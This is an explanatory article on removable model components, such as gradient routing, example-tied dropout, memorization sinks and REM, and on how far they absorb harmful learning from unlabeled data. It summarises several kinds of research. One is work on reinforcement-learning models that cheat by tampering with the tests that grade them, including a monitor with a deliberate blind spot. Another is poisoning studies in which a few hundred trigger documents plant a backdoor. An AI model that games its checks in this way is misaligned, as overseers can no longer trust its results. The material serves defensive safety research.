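# Can removable model components absorb harmful learning from unlabeled data?

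## The question and the terms it uses

A neural network learns whatever its training data contains, including things its developers would rather it did not know, such as how to work with a dangerous virus or cheat on a programming test. One family of training methods steers the unwanted learning into a set-aside part of the network, called the removable component, and deletes that part before anyone uses the model. The remaining parameters are called the kept weights. Steering is fairly straightforward when someone has labeled the harmful examples. It is much less clear what happens to unlabeled harmful examples, which a large dataset nearly always contains.

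### What a filter leaves behind

The obvious way to keep a model from learning from harmful documents is data filtering, which means running a classifier over the corpus, dropping everything it flags and training on the rest. Suppose an invented corpus has one million documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. A classifier that finds 90% of the harmful documents removes 9,000 and misses 1,000, which the model trains on like any others. In a corpus ten times as large with the same share of harmful documents, the same classifier misses 10,000.

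The harmful documents are the forget data, and the rest are the retain data. A label marks a document as forget data, so an unlabeled document may be either kind. The discovery rate is the share of all forget data that is labeled, here 90%. People who build classifiers call this recall and pair it with precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful.

Real filters force a choice between missing harmful documents and discarding harmless ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for hazardous biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites that filter as reaching only 44% precision at 98% recall. Those figures are for its first stage, which flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 listed keywords. An optional second stage uses a small language model to recheck the flagged documents and restore some of them.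 At the first stage's rates, the filter would miss 200 harmful documents in the invented corpus and discard about 12,500 harmless ones.

Even that overstates the precision to expect on pretraining data, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous and precision falls as harmful documents get rarer. The keyword list flagged 8.42% of documents in the actual pretraining corpus. A filter that dropped the same share of the invented corpus would discard 84,200 documents, of which at most 10,000 could be harmful.

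*DETER* (2026) notes that a classifier's false negatives leave unwanted material available for ordinary pretraining, while its false positives remove material the developer wanted. A developer can trade precision for recall by lowering the score at which the classifier flags a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that even low-quality classifiers can work well this way, given enough pretraining compute.

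Filtering the training data is a serious alternative to removable components. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous text, with no visible damage to unrelated abilities. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed weapons-related text and cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to a random-performance baseline. According to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering out whole domains of science or engineering seems to build durable safeguards, but filtering for toxicity or niche scientific topics does not.

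Even 1,000 harmful documents missed by a filter could do a lot of harm. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget data. The filtered models' command of Spanish rose quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. They also cite data-poisoning research in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of documents missed by a filter, their number matters more than their percentage, and a fixed error rate does more harm in a larger corpus because more documents get through.

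*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) itself raises the natural objection to removable components: if the labels are good enough to steer learning, "why not use those labels to filter the data?" For the 9,000 labeled documents, there is often no good answer. An exception is when developers want two versions of a model, one with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and one without. A removable component gives them both from a single training run. Otherwise, the main reason to use one instead of filtering is to deal with the 1,000 unlabeled documents.

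### How a network learns, and where

Training adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it computes. In the forward pass, the network takes an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong that output is. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is 1.39 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 25%, and 1.20 if it gave it 30%.

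The backward pass then works out, from the last layer to the first, how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient. A gradient update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The gradient has an entry for every parameter, so by default one document about viruses nudges weights all over the network. Nothing in the formula keeps the virus lesson in one place.

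Gradient routing determines which parameters each example may update, based on the kind of data. The simplest version sets some entries of the gradient to zero. The forward pass can still run through the whole network.

Developers can put a removable component in several places in a model. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads transfer information between token positions (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024). The MLP processes each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how strongly the neuron contributes to the layer's output.

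Ablation means switching a component off. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) ablates neurons by setting their activations to zero and leaving the others alone. A neuron whose activation is always zero adds nothing to the output, so a developer can delete its weights with the same result.

An adapter is a small trainable add-on to an already trained network. The best-known design, low-rank adaptation, comes from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It freezes an existing weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so a layer that computed W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size used in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If B has two columns and A has two rows, together they hold only 49,152. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins, and subtracting BA afterwards restores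 the original matrix. This makes an adapter easy to delete, but it does not guarantee that the adapter learned what the developer wants to remove, particularly when a second adapter, which the developer means to keep, is trained alongside it.

A mixture of experts splits a layer into several sub-networks, called experts, and uses a gate to set how much each one contributes for a given input. The gate is normally learned during training, and the way it divides inputs among the experts may not match any category people care about. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate modules but replaces the learned gate with data labels. The labels determine which module takes part, so the developer knows beforehand which one to delete.

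These components are used at different stages of training. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches a model to predict text from a huge corpus. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely.

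### Three meanings of "unlabeled"

The problem is easiest when the 1,000 missed documents are a random draw from the 10,000. They then resemble the 9,000 labeled ones in everything except the label, so whatever a component learns from the labeled documents should apply to them too. Experimenters can create this situation by hiding labels at random. In one experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) labeled a random 20% of the cheating solutions in a set of coding transcripts and left the other 80% unlabeled.

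Suppose the classifier catches every hazardous research paper and misses every hazardous forum post. The discovery rate might still be 90%, but the missed 10% would all be forum posts, and the component would have no labeled examples of them. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar concern. Their expert-labeled documents were almost all scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, so they used a language model to rewrite papers in those forms and broaden the classifier's training.

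Ward and colleagues deliberately built a monitor with such a blind spot. Their model solved arithmetic puzzles by returning a solution and the code that tests it, so it could cheat by tampering with the test. The monitor, a program that flags bad attempts, caught every test rewritten to pass trivially but never caught a subtler cheat, deleting the rule that each number may appear only once.

In the last case, nobody has labeled any training examples. Directing the unwanted learning into a component then requires something other than labels, such as the component's starting values or a scheme that gives each training example its own parameters.

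Success in one of these cases is weak evidence about the others. In the puzzle experiment, routing updates by the monitor's flags and then deleting one adapter brought every type of cheating close to zero, including the types the monitor could not see. Ward and colleagues also ran a control with the same pair of adapters, in which they ignored the monitor and let every attempt update both. After they deleted one adapter, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts. The two runs differed only in the use of labels, though a design meant to work without labels might do better than this control.

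Cloud and colleagues tested an expert-based design called DEMix, in which one expert handles the labeled forget stories and another handles everything else. When every forget story was labeled, deleting the forget expert removed the model's ability on those stories. When labels were randomly missing, the model was better at forget stories after the deletion than before it, at every lower discovery rate they tried. The remaining expert had trained on all the unlabeled forget stories, along with a much larger body of ordinary text.

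Ordinary labeling errors probably fall somewhere between the random draw and the clean blind spot. Ward and colleagues, who used a random 20%, acknowledge that realistic errors depend on context. A single discovery rate doesn't capture that dependence, however precisely it is measured.

### Three conditions for success

A removable component can solve the problem of the 1,000 documents only if it takes up what the model learns from them. Filtering has no such requirement because it has no separate component, and documents that get past the classifier train the model's only weights. With a component in place, an unlabeled harmful document may update both the component and the kept weights, and the hope is that most of the change lands in the component. Cloud and colleagues named that outcome absorption. If every label were correct, there would be nothing to absorb, so Shilov and colleagues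 say they neither expect nor aim to beat a perfect filter.

The kept weights must also not learn the same thing. They can learn it even if the component has, because a network can store an ability twice. If the component holds complete knowledge of virology and the kept weights hold a second copy, deleting the component accomplishes very little. Leakage is the unwanted learning from unlabeled examples that ends up in the kept weights.

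With a removable component, the developer chooses where unwanted knowledge will go before training starts, and so doesn't have to search for it later. Unlearning means training a model on everything and then trying to erase the unwanted knowledge. By then, that knowledge is spread through weights the developer intends to keep, and it is hard to find. Cloud and colleagues cite models that quickly relearned a concept after researchers had cut out the neurons involved, and suggest that the precise sub-network behind an ability may be very difficult to identify after training.

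A relearning test helps distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. The tester fine-tunes the finished model on forget data and measures how long the lost ability takes to return. Fast relearning suggests that the method hid the knowledge and left most of it in place. Shilov and colleagues used this test after trying to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, a standard method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of the forget data, the model returned to an untreated model's level in biology within 50 steps. After deletion of a removable component, this took 350 steps. Models trained on filtered data took 325 or 350 steps, depending on how strict the filter was. Roland and colleagues also found fast relearning with a different unlearning method and an 800-million-parameter model, where fine-tuning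 on 512 sequences of text mostly reversed the unlearning.

Lastly, the kept weights have to work on their own. A filtered model meets this condition automatically, because it was trained without a removable component. Unlearning edits a complete model and has to avoid breaking it. In a network with a removable component, the component is switched on for much of training, so the kept weights can come to depend on it, a problem known as co-adaptation. The condition also rules out a trivial way of meeting the other two. A developer could send all learning, good and bad, into the component and then delete it, which would leave the kept weights free of harmful knowledge but useless.

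Milder versions of that failure are a real risk, partly because of unlabeled data. In Ward and colleagues' method, every attempt that the monitor does not flag updates both adapters, and these attempts include most honest solutions. Some of the skill the developers wanted may therefore end up in the adapter they delete.

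## Parameters tied to individual training examples

One way to avoid needing labels is to give every training example, good or bad, a few parameters of its own. These may absorb what the network can learn only from that example, while what it learns from many examples goes into the shared parameters. After training, the developer deletes the example-specific parameters, which should remove any error found in only one example without anyone having to identify it.

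### Example-tied dropout

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) first asked where a network stores what it has memorized. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Before training, they changed the answers for a random 10% of the training images to a wrong class. Researchers call this label noise, where "label" means the answer attached to an image, not a mark of forget data. A random wrong answer follows no rule, so the network can reproduce it only by memorizing that image.

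Maini and colleagues then switched off neurons one at a time, the most important first, until the network's output for a given image changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. The neurons were scattered across the layers, so there was no single layer to remove. They therefore chose where memorization would happen before training the network.

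Ordinary dropout switches off a new random set of neurons at every training step, while in example-tied dropout the set depends on the example. In each layer, some neurons are shared and stay on for every image. Each image also gets a random selection of the remaining neurons, called memorization neurons. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that this selection is made before training and stays fixed.

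For example, a layer of 100 neurons might have 40 that all images share, and each image might be assigned 12 of the other 60. Whenever an image comes up in training, the network runs with the 40 shared neurons and that image's 12, and the update can change both groups. At test time, all 60 of the unshared neurons are off for every image.

Maini and colleagues tried this on three datasets, each with 10% of its answers wrong. The table shows the share of images where the network's output matched the dataset's answer, before and after they deleted the memorization neurons.

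| Dataset | Training images with right answers | Training images with wrong answers | Unseen test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The middle column is close to what a network would score if it had learned nothing from the wrong answers, so very little of that learning leaked into the kept weights. After deletion, the network misclassifies 17.3% of unseen CIFAR-10 images. If those errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, it would give any particular wrong answer 1.9% of the time, compared with the actual 3.1%. The same calculation gives 1.2% for SVHN and 0.08% for MNIST.

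A smaller network would not have had the same effect. Maini and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary dropout and with a sparse network, using the same fraction of neurons or parameters. Both networks still reproduced more than 99% of the wrong answers.

Deleting the private neurons also makes the network misclassify some training images that had right answers. In the CIFAR-10 network, most of these images were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabeled in the original dataset. An unusual image with a right answer depends on its private neurons just as an image with a wrong answer does, so deletion affects both. Developers can reduce this effect by making more neurons shared, but the network then reproduces more wrong answers. In one series of runs, raising the shared fraction from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on right answers from 86.9% to 95.0%, and the share of wrong answers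 reproduced from 2.8% to 6.9%.

These results all came at a discovery rate of zero. The method requires an identifier for each example, such as its position in the dataset, but no information about whether the example is bad. However, the errors in these experiments were random. Schoepf and colleagues found that when bad examples share a pattern, the shared neurons learn it and example-tied dropout fails.

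### One number per example

The private parameters can be much simpler than a set of neurons. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, gave each example a single trainable number, b_i. During training, the network f has to match the answer ỹ_i, which may be wrong, with the help of that number:

f(θ, x_i) + λb_i ≈ ỹ_i

Here θ stands for the shared weights, x_i for the input and λ for a constant that sets how much b_i can contribute. Each b_i starts at zero, and only example i updates it. After training, the developer discards the b_i and uses f alone.

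Suppose ten near-identical photographs show an airplane. The correct label is +1, but one photograph is mislabeled −1. Let f be a single number w, shared by all ten, and let λ be 1. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, ends with w at 8/11, or about 0.73. Each correctly labeled image has a b_i of 0.27, and the mislabeled one has a b_i of −1.73. Because the nine correct labels outweigh the wrong one in determining w, most of the mislabeled image's error goes into its own b_i. With the b's removed, the model classifies all ten images as airplanes. If all ten had been labeled −1, w would have ended at −0.91, and removing the b's would not have corrected the mistake.

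A real network has enough parameters to memorize the odd image without any help, so the toy case leaves out the hard part. Hu and colleagues prove a result for networks that do have this capacity, provided they are extremely wide. In such a network, the weights hardly move from their starting values, and the output is almost a linear function of them. Given squared error, a small enough step size and an initial output near zero, training with the b's produces

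f*(x) = k(x, X)ᵀ (k(X, X) + λ²I)⁻¹ ỹ

where X is the set of training inputs, ỹ their answers with the errors included, and I the identity matrix. The kernel k measures how much a training step on one input also changes the output on another. Without the b's, the λ²I term is missing and the network fits every wrong answer exactly. With it, the formula is kernel ridge regression, a standard method that gives up an exact fit in return for a smoother function.

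The same theorem somewhat weakens the case for private parameters, because in this setting an ordinary penalty works as well as the b's and leaves nothing to delete. The shared weights follow exactly the same path when trained without the b's but with a penalty of (λ²/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖² for moving away from their starting values θ(0).

Hu and colleagues then bound the error on clean data. For two classes, where each answer flips independently with probability p below one half, the error rate is at most

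((λ + c)/2) √(yᵀk(X, X)⁻¹y / n) + c′√p / ((1 − 2p)λ)

plus terms that vanish as the number of examples n grows. The vector y holds the true answers, and c and c′ are constants. A larger λ shrinks the second term, which comes from the wrong answers, but enlarges the first, because the b's then take up more of the true pattern too. If the true pattern is simple enough for yᵀk(X, X)⁻¹y to grow much more slowly than n, a slowly growing λ sends both terms to zero. The proof relies on the flips being independent, so it says nothing about errors with a common cause.

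The method also worked on ResNet-34, a larger image classifier that Hu and colleagues think probably falls outside their theory. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it reached 88.9% test accuracy, compared with 85.9% for ordinary training stopped at its best point. With 60% wrong, the accuracies were 83.9% and 78.7%.

The toy case shows one weakness of ridge regression, because every correct image put 0.27 into a number that the developer later deleted. *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by replacing b_i with u_i² − v_i², where u_i and v_i start very close to zero. The slope for u_i is proportional to u_i, so u_i barely changes at first and then grows exponentially for as long as the error persists. For most images, the shared network removes the error before u_i or v_i grows much, but for a wrong answer the error persists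 and the correction grows. In the airplane example, with a suitable ratio between the learning rates, w ends at exactly 1, the nine correct images have corrections of zero, and the wrong one has a correction of −2.

Liu and colleagues prove that this separation can be exact in a linear model with more parameters than examples. The steps must be very small, the starting values close to zero and the learning rates suitably matched. The condition on the data is

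k²r < N/(4μ)

where N is the number of examples and k the number with wrong answers. The rank r counts the independent patterns the shared model can express over the training set. The coherence μ is at least 1 and rises when those patterns concentrate on a few examples. The airplane example satisfies the condition, with 1 on the left and 2.5 on the right.

The guarantee covers far fewer errors than the method handles in experiments. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the condition allows at most 111 wrong answers, even in the best possible case, where r and μ are both 1. The experiments used between 10,000 and 40,000. With 40% wrong answers, the method reached 90.1% test accuracy, against 82.7% for ordinary training. With 80%, it reached 68.3%, ahead of ordinary training at 59.3% but behind a rival method at 73.9%. The method also helped with errors that had not been added deliberately.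 On Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs whose answers came from the surrounding text, it reached 73.5% accuracy, against 69.1% for ordinary training.

Both methods depend on training on the same example repeatedly. On the first visit to an example, b_i is still zero, so the shared weights get the same update they would without b_i. Only on later visits can b_i fit part of the example in place of the shared weights. An image classifier usually trains on its data dozens of times, but a language model may train on a given document only once.

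Private corrections to the output also require a very large number of parameters for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a separate correction for every possible token at every position in a 1,000-token document would take 50 million numbers. Private neurons inside the network require fewer parameters because many documents can use the same neurons in different combinations.

### Memorization Sinks

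In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) extended example-tied dropout to language models, which tend to memorize text that occurs many times in a corpus. The researchers wanted the model to learn general language from such text without being able to recite it.

In the small-scale experiments, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer are shared and the other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each text sequence has an ID number that seeds a random choice of 30% of the pool, so the same sinks are active each time the sequence appears. All sinks are turned off for evaluation. There are far fewer sinks than sequences, so each sink is active for many sequences.

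In the larger experiments, the ID is a hash of the document's tokens, a number computed from the text, so exact copies get the same ID without anyone having to mark them. A paraphrase, or a copy with one word changed, would generally get a different ID.

The shared neurons train on every sequence, so they could in principle memorize the repeated text too. Ghosal and colleagues' argument for why most of it ends up in the sinks begins with ordinary training, where each update on a repeated sequence makes that sequence more likely. Updates on other sequences then partly undo this, so the model has to learn the sequence again at the next repetition. This cycle of learning and forgetting occurs throughout the network.

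A sink is active for only some of the other sequences, so fewer updates disturb it than disturb the shared neurons. When the repeated sequence comes back, its sinks still store much of the text, so the loss is already low and the gradient reaching the shared neurons is small. What the shared neurons memorized earlier therefore fades. In this account, the first update changes both the sinks and the shared neurons, but memorization ends up in the sinks because it survives there.

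Ghosal and colleagues formalize this for a model with one trained layer that processes one sequence per step. Over N steps, k of them on the repeated sequence, the shared neurons' contribution to the score of the memorized next token is at most

γk(1 − c) − γ(N − k)εc

where γ is the step size, ε the smallest overlap between the repeated sequence's activations and those of any other sequence, and c the lowest probability the model ever gives a token. The first term is learning and the second is forgetting. For the sinks, the number of disturbing steps shrinks to the fraction of other sequences that use them. If a sequence returns every 40 steps, a shared neuron goes through 39 other updates in between, and a sink that is active for 30% of sequences goes through about 12.

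The proof assumes that no other sequence has the same next token as the memorized one. This is reasonable for a passage that exists in one version, but it fits poorly when several documents state the same dangerous fact, because updates on the other documents would reinforce the fact in the shared neurons.

Independent evidence supports the forgetting half of the cycle. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traced memorized sequences through the training of the openly released Pythia language models. Updates from other training data counteracted memorization of duplicated sequences and caused forgetting, which explains why the models need so many repetitions to memorize them. Ghosal and colleagues also tracked one repeated sequence, whose loss swung widely under ordinary training but stayed lower and steadier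 with sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues ran a small test using a model with 344 million parameters and simple children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. When a model was trained with sinks and the sinks were then deleted, its loss on those stories was roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. Its loss on unseen stories, a measure of general language ability, was about the same as after ordinary training and lower than when the repeated stories were left out, so the shared neurons had kept what was useful in those stories. This gave sinks an advantage over gradient masking, a form of gradient routing that the researchers tried first and found to harm general ability.

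They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories mixed in. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on unseen ones. The rest of the gap remained, so the kept weights had also memorized a good deal. Loss on unseen stories was equal to or lower than that of a model that saw each story only once. With heavier repetition, the sinks removed more of the memorization.

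The method also depends on consistent IDs. When Ghosal and colleagues gave a repeated story a random ID on 10% of its appearances, the sinks still isolated it well, but at 50% the isolation was much weaker. This fits the argument, since a story paired with unfamiliar sinks has a high loss again, which causes large updates to the shared neurons that help them learn it. Making each sink active for 70% of sequences also broke the isolation.

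Neither test used carefully built prompts to try to extract the remaining text; Ghosal and colleagues leave that to future work. Both tests measured memorization of exact wording, and a model can lose a document's wording while keeping the knowledge in it.

### Neurons assigned by source

Memorization Sinks removes the private part of every sequence at once. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead assigns the sinks by source, which can be a document, a publisher or a cluster of related texts. In these models, called NULLs, a developer can remove one source and keep the others.

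Their largest experiment treated each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a source. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the whole collection seven times. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article activated 100 of the sinks. Two articles therefore share only one or two sinks on average, although each sink is active for about 75,000 articles.

To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues turned articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the model's probability for the right answer with its probabilities for plausible wrong ones. To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and switched on those of the most similar other article. The model mostly lost facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. Some article-specific facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict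 those. Two standard unlearning methods damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed facts from the target article.

A second model was trained on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with the books treated as one source. With that source's sinks turned off, the model matched a comparison model never trained on the books, both in its loss on their text and in answering questions about them. In a relearning test, it learned the books no faster than the comparison model, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method. On four general benchmarks, the NULLs model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

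This is strong evidence that private neurons can hold knowledge as well as exact wording. It is less useful for the problem of unlabeled data, because an unlabeled harmful article may be isolated in its own 100 neurons and still stay in the model if nobody knows to switch them off. Putting all seven books into one source in the Harry Potter test amounted to labeling them. The design also preserves facts that several sources state, which suits a copyright request against a single publisher but is wrong for removing a dangerous method described in many papers.

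Switching sinks off leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone with access to the weights could switch the sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can instead delete a source's sinks by permanently setting them to zero, but their tests only switched them off. With the Wikipedia settings, deletion would soon use up the pool of sinks, because each article uses 1.25% of it. Deleting the sinks for 55 randomly chosen articles would erase about half of the pool, including about half of what the sinks hold for every other article.

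Leakage depended on how much the sources' sinks overlapped. In a test on a quarter of Wikipedia, shrinking the pool of sinks but keeping the same number per article slightly widened the gap between the model with its sinks turned off and a retrained model. Ghosal and colleagues did not test models above one billion parameters or removal requests that cut across the sources chosen before training.

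### Rare groups in ordinary data

Private neurons can also improve how a classifier handles rare, correctly labeled cases. *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) applied example-tied dropout to the task of classifying hair as blond or not in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Only about 1% of the training images show blond men, so a network can do well by associating blond hair with women and memorizing the exceptions.

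Nanfack and Belilovsky did not tell the network which images belonged to which group. Test accuracy for the worst-performing group leveled out at about 45% with the memorization neurons on, but was about 80% with them off. In a benchmark with more careful tuning, the gain was smaller, from 69.1% for ordinary training to 75.6%. Worst-group accuracy also rose on the benchmark's other four datasets, which covered animal photographs, chest X-rays and text.

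The direction of the effect is surprising because the deleted neurons were meant to hold the exceptions, and the shared neurons could still have learned the shortcut from the majority. Nanfack and Belilovsky assume that the shared neurons memorize less because the private neurons memorize instead, but they do not test this assumption.

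## Isolated errors and shared patterns

Example-tied dropout worked in Maini and colleagues' tests, where the errors had nothing in common. But much of the unwanted material in real datasets shares patterns. Documents about dangerous viruses use the same terms and rely on the same biology, and programs that cheat tend to do so in a handful of ways. As bad examples become more alike, private neurons can absorb less of what the model learns from them.

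### Measuring regularity

Regularity is the degree to which unwanted examples resemble one another. To measure it, Schoepf and colleagues recommend the consistency score from *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). To score an example, a researcher leaves it out, trains networks on random samples of the other examples, and counts how often they give its recorded answer. Jiang and colleagues compare this to English past tenses. Someone who knows "kissed" and "kicked" will get "brewed" right without having seen it, but can't work out "went" from other verbs. "Sang" falls in between, because "rang" follows the same pattern.

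In Schoepf and colleagues' version, the samples come only from the corrupted examples:

C(x, y) = E_n [ E_D [ P( f(x; D \ {(x, y)}) = y ) ] ]

Here x is an image and y is its recorded answer, which may be wrong. D is a random sample of n corrupted examples, and f(x; D \ {(x, y)}) is the answer from a network trained on D without the example (x, y). The inner average is over samples of size n, and the outer average is over values of n from zero to the size of the whole corrupted set. A score near 1 means that a network can learn to answer y for x from the other corrupted examples alone.

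The score depends on the rest of the data and on the network. Jiang and colleagues write that "a regular example in isolation is no different to an outlier". They add that a picture of a purple forest would be an outlier for most networks but could be highly regular for one that takes only grayscale input.

### Three ways to corrupt a dataset

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 training images in one of three ways. They ranked the corruptions by how each was built, not by computed scores, but rough scores for CIFAR-10 are easy to work out.

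- **Random swaps** give each chosen image a random wrong class. A network trained on the other corrupted images can at best rule out the true class and guess among the other nine, so the average score is at most 0.11.
- **Class confusion** exchanges the answers of two classes, such as cats and dogs, for some of their images. A network trained only on exchanged images would learn the reversed rule about as well as it can tell cats from dogs, which puts the score somewhere between 0.5 and 1.
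- **A trigger** is a small patch of white pixels in the bottom right corner, and every image with the patch gets the answer "airplane". The score is close to 1.

The formula leaves out the opposing effect of clean data. Training on about 9,000 correctly labeled cats and dogs counteracts the effect of the 1,000 with exchanged labels. Almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the trigger, because clean images don't have the patch.

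### Why private neurons miss the trigger

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) uses two measures that help explain the failure. An example's self-influence is how much training on it raises the chance that the network gives the recorded answer for that example. Its cross-influence is how much training on it raises that chance for a different example. A photograph of a cat recorded as a chair has high self-influence, because a network would not classify it as a chair without training on it. One triggered image among 1,000 has almost no self-influence, because the other 999 teach the same response. Deleting that image's private neurons therefore changes very little.

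Each shared neuron also gets more updates from the triggered images, because it is on for all 1,000 of them in every pass through the data. In Schoepf and colleagues' setup, each image uses 20% of the private neurons, so any one private neuron is on for only about 200 triggered images. The updates from triggered images all push the shared neurons in the same direction. Once the shared neurons have learned the trigger, the loss on triggered images is low and the private neurons have little left to learn. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that networks learn regular examples sooner than irregular ones.

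In Schoepf and colleagues' tests, example-tied dropout helped with random swaps and class confusion but made almost no difference to the trigger, and shrinking the network didn't help with the trigger either. When they gave all the corrupted images the same set of private neurons, deleting those neurons worked on the trigger too. Private neurons can therefore hold a shared pattern, but this experiment needed a label on every corrupted image. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that if known bad examples stay in the training data and share a set of neurons, those neurons might also absorb similar unlabeled examples, but they did not test this.

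### What a few examples can teach

When bad examples share a pattern, a network can learn all of it from a few missed ones. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put the trigger on 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then removed a random share of the 500 and retrained from scratch. The trigger still worked after they removed 80% of them, leaving 100. With class confusion, each further batch they removed brought some improvement. A missed image in the random-swap case mostly affects only the network's answer for that image.

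Language models can also learn a trigger from very few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. A filter that discovers 90% of such documents would miss 250 out of 2,500. These documents all contained the same phrase. Ordinary harmful text is less uniform, so a model may need more of it to learn anything.

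The same resemblance can help the developer, because a few labeled examples may be enough to find the pattern. Goel and colleagues tested selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for labeled bad examples than for other data. It removed the trigger with only 50 of the 500 images labeled, but it lowered accuracy on other images by about nine percentage points and did not help with class confusion. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights were extremely important for the trigger, while class confusion was spread more evenly across the network.

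Dampening edits existing weights, so this result doesn't show that a removable component would absorb the pattern. Triantafillou and colleagues list as an open question how many labeled examples a method needs and how that number depends on regularity.

### Redirection for Erasing Memory

Schoepf and colleagues' own method, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), adds a removable component to an already trained network and uses the labeled examples to move the corruption into that component.

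1. **Expand.** REM adds new, randomly initialized neurons to the network's layers. Call the original weights θ₁ and the new ones θ₂.
2. **Remove.** REM trains θ₁ to stop giving the recorded answers for the labeled bad examples, until it gives them less than 20% of the time. This step uses no other data, so unlabeled bad examples cannot teach the corruption again, but it damages the network's general accuracy.
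3. **Repair and redirect.** REM trains θ₁ and θ₂ together on the whole dataset, including the bad examples. All of θ₁ is on for every image, while a mask selects 20% of the new neurons. The labeled bad examples all share one mask, and every other image has its own random mask.
4. **Delete.** After up to ten passes through the data, REM discards θ₂.

The loss in the third step has two parts. With the setting used in the experiments, and arranged so that training lowers it, it is

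L = 2 E[log(1 + r_all)] − 2 E[log(1 + r_forget)]

where r_all is the full network's loss on the whole dataset, divided by its loss at the start. The ratio r_forget is the same thing for θ₁ alone on the labeled bad examples. To lower L, the network has to fit all the data with the new neurons on, yet do badly on the labeled bad examples with them off. It can do both by storing the bad answers in θ₂.

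The second term also drives the removal step. It adapts negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method for language models. Its logarithm weakens the pressure to do badly as r_forget grows, which limits the damage to the rest of the network. Plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on bad examples, lacks this weakening effect.

An unlabeled triggered image gets a random mask instead of the shared one, but the random mask includes about a fifth of the same neurons. If those neurons have already learned the trigger from labeled images, they may supply part of the wrong answer and leave less for θ₁ to learn. In one test with half of the triggered images labeled, the original weights gave the trigger's answer for 99% of triggered images at the start and about 10% after five passes. The network still gave that answer when the new neurons were on.

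### How REM compares with its rivals

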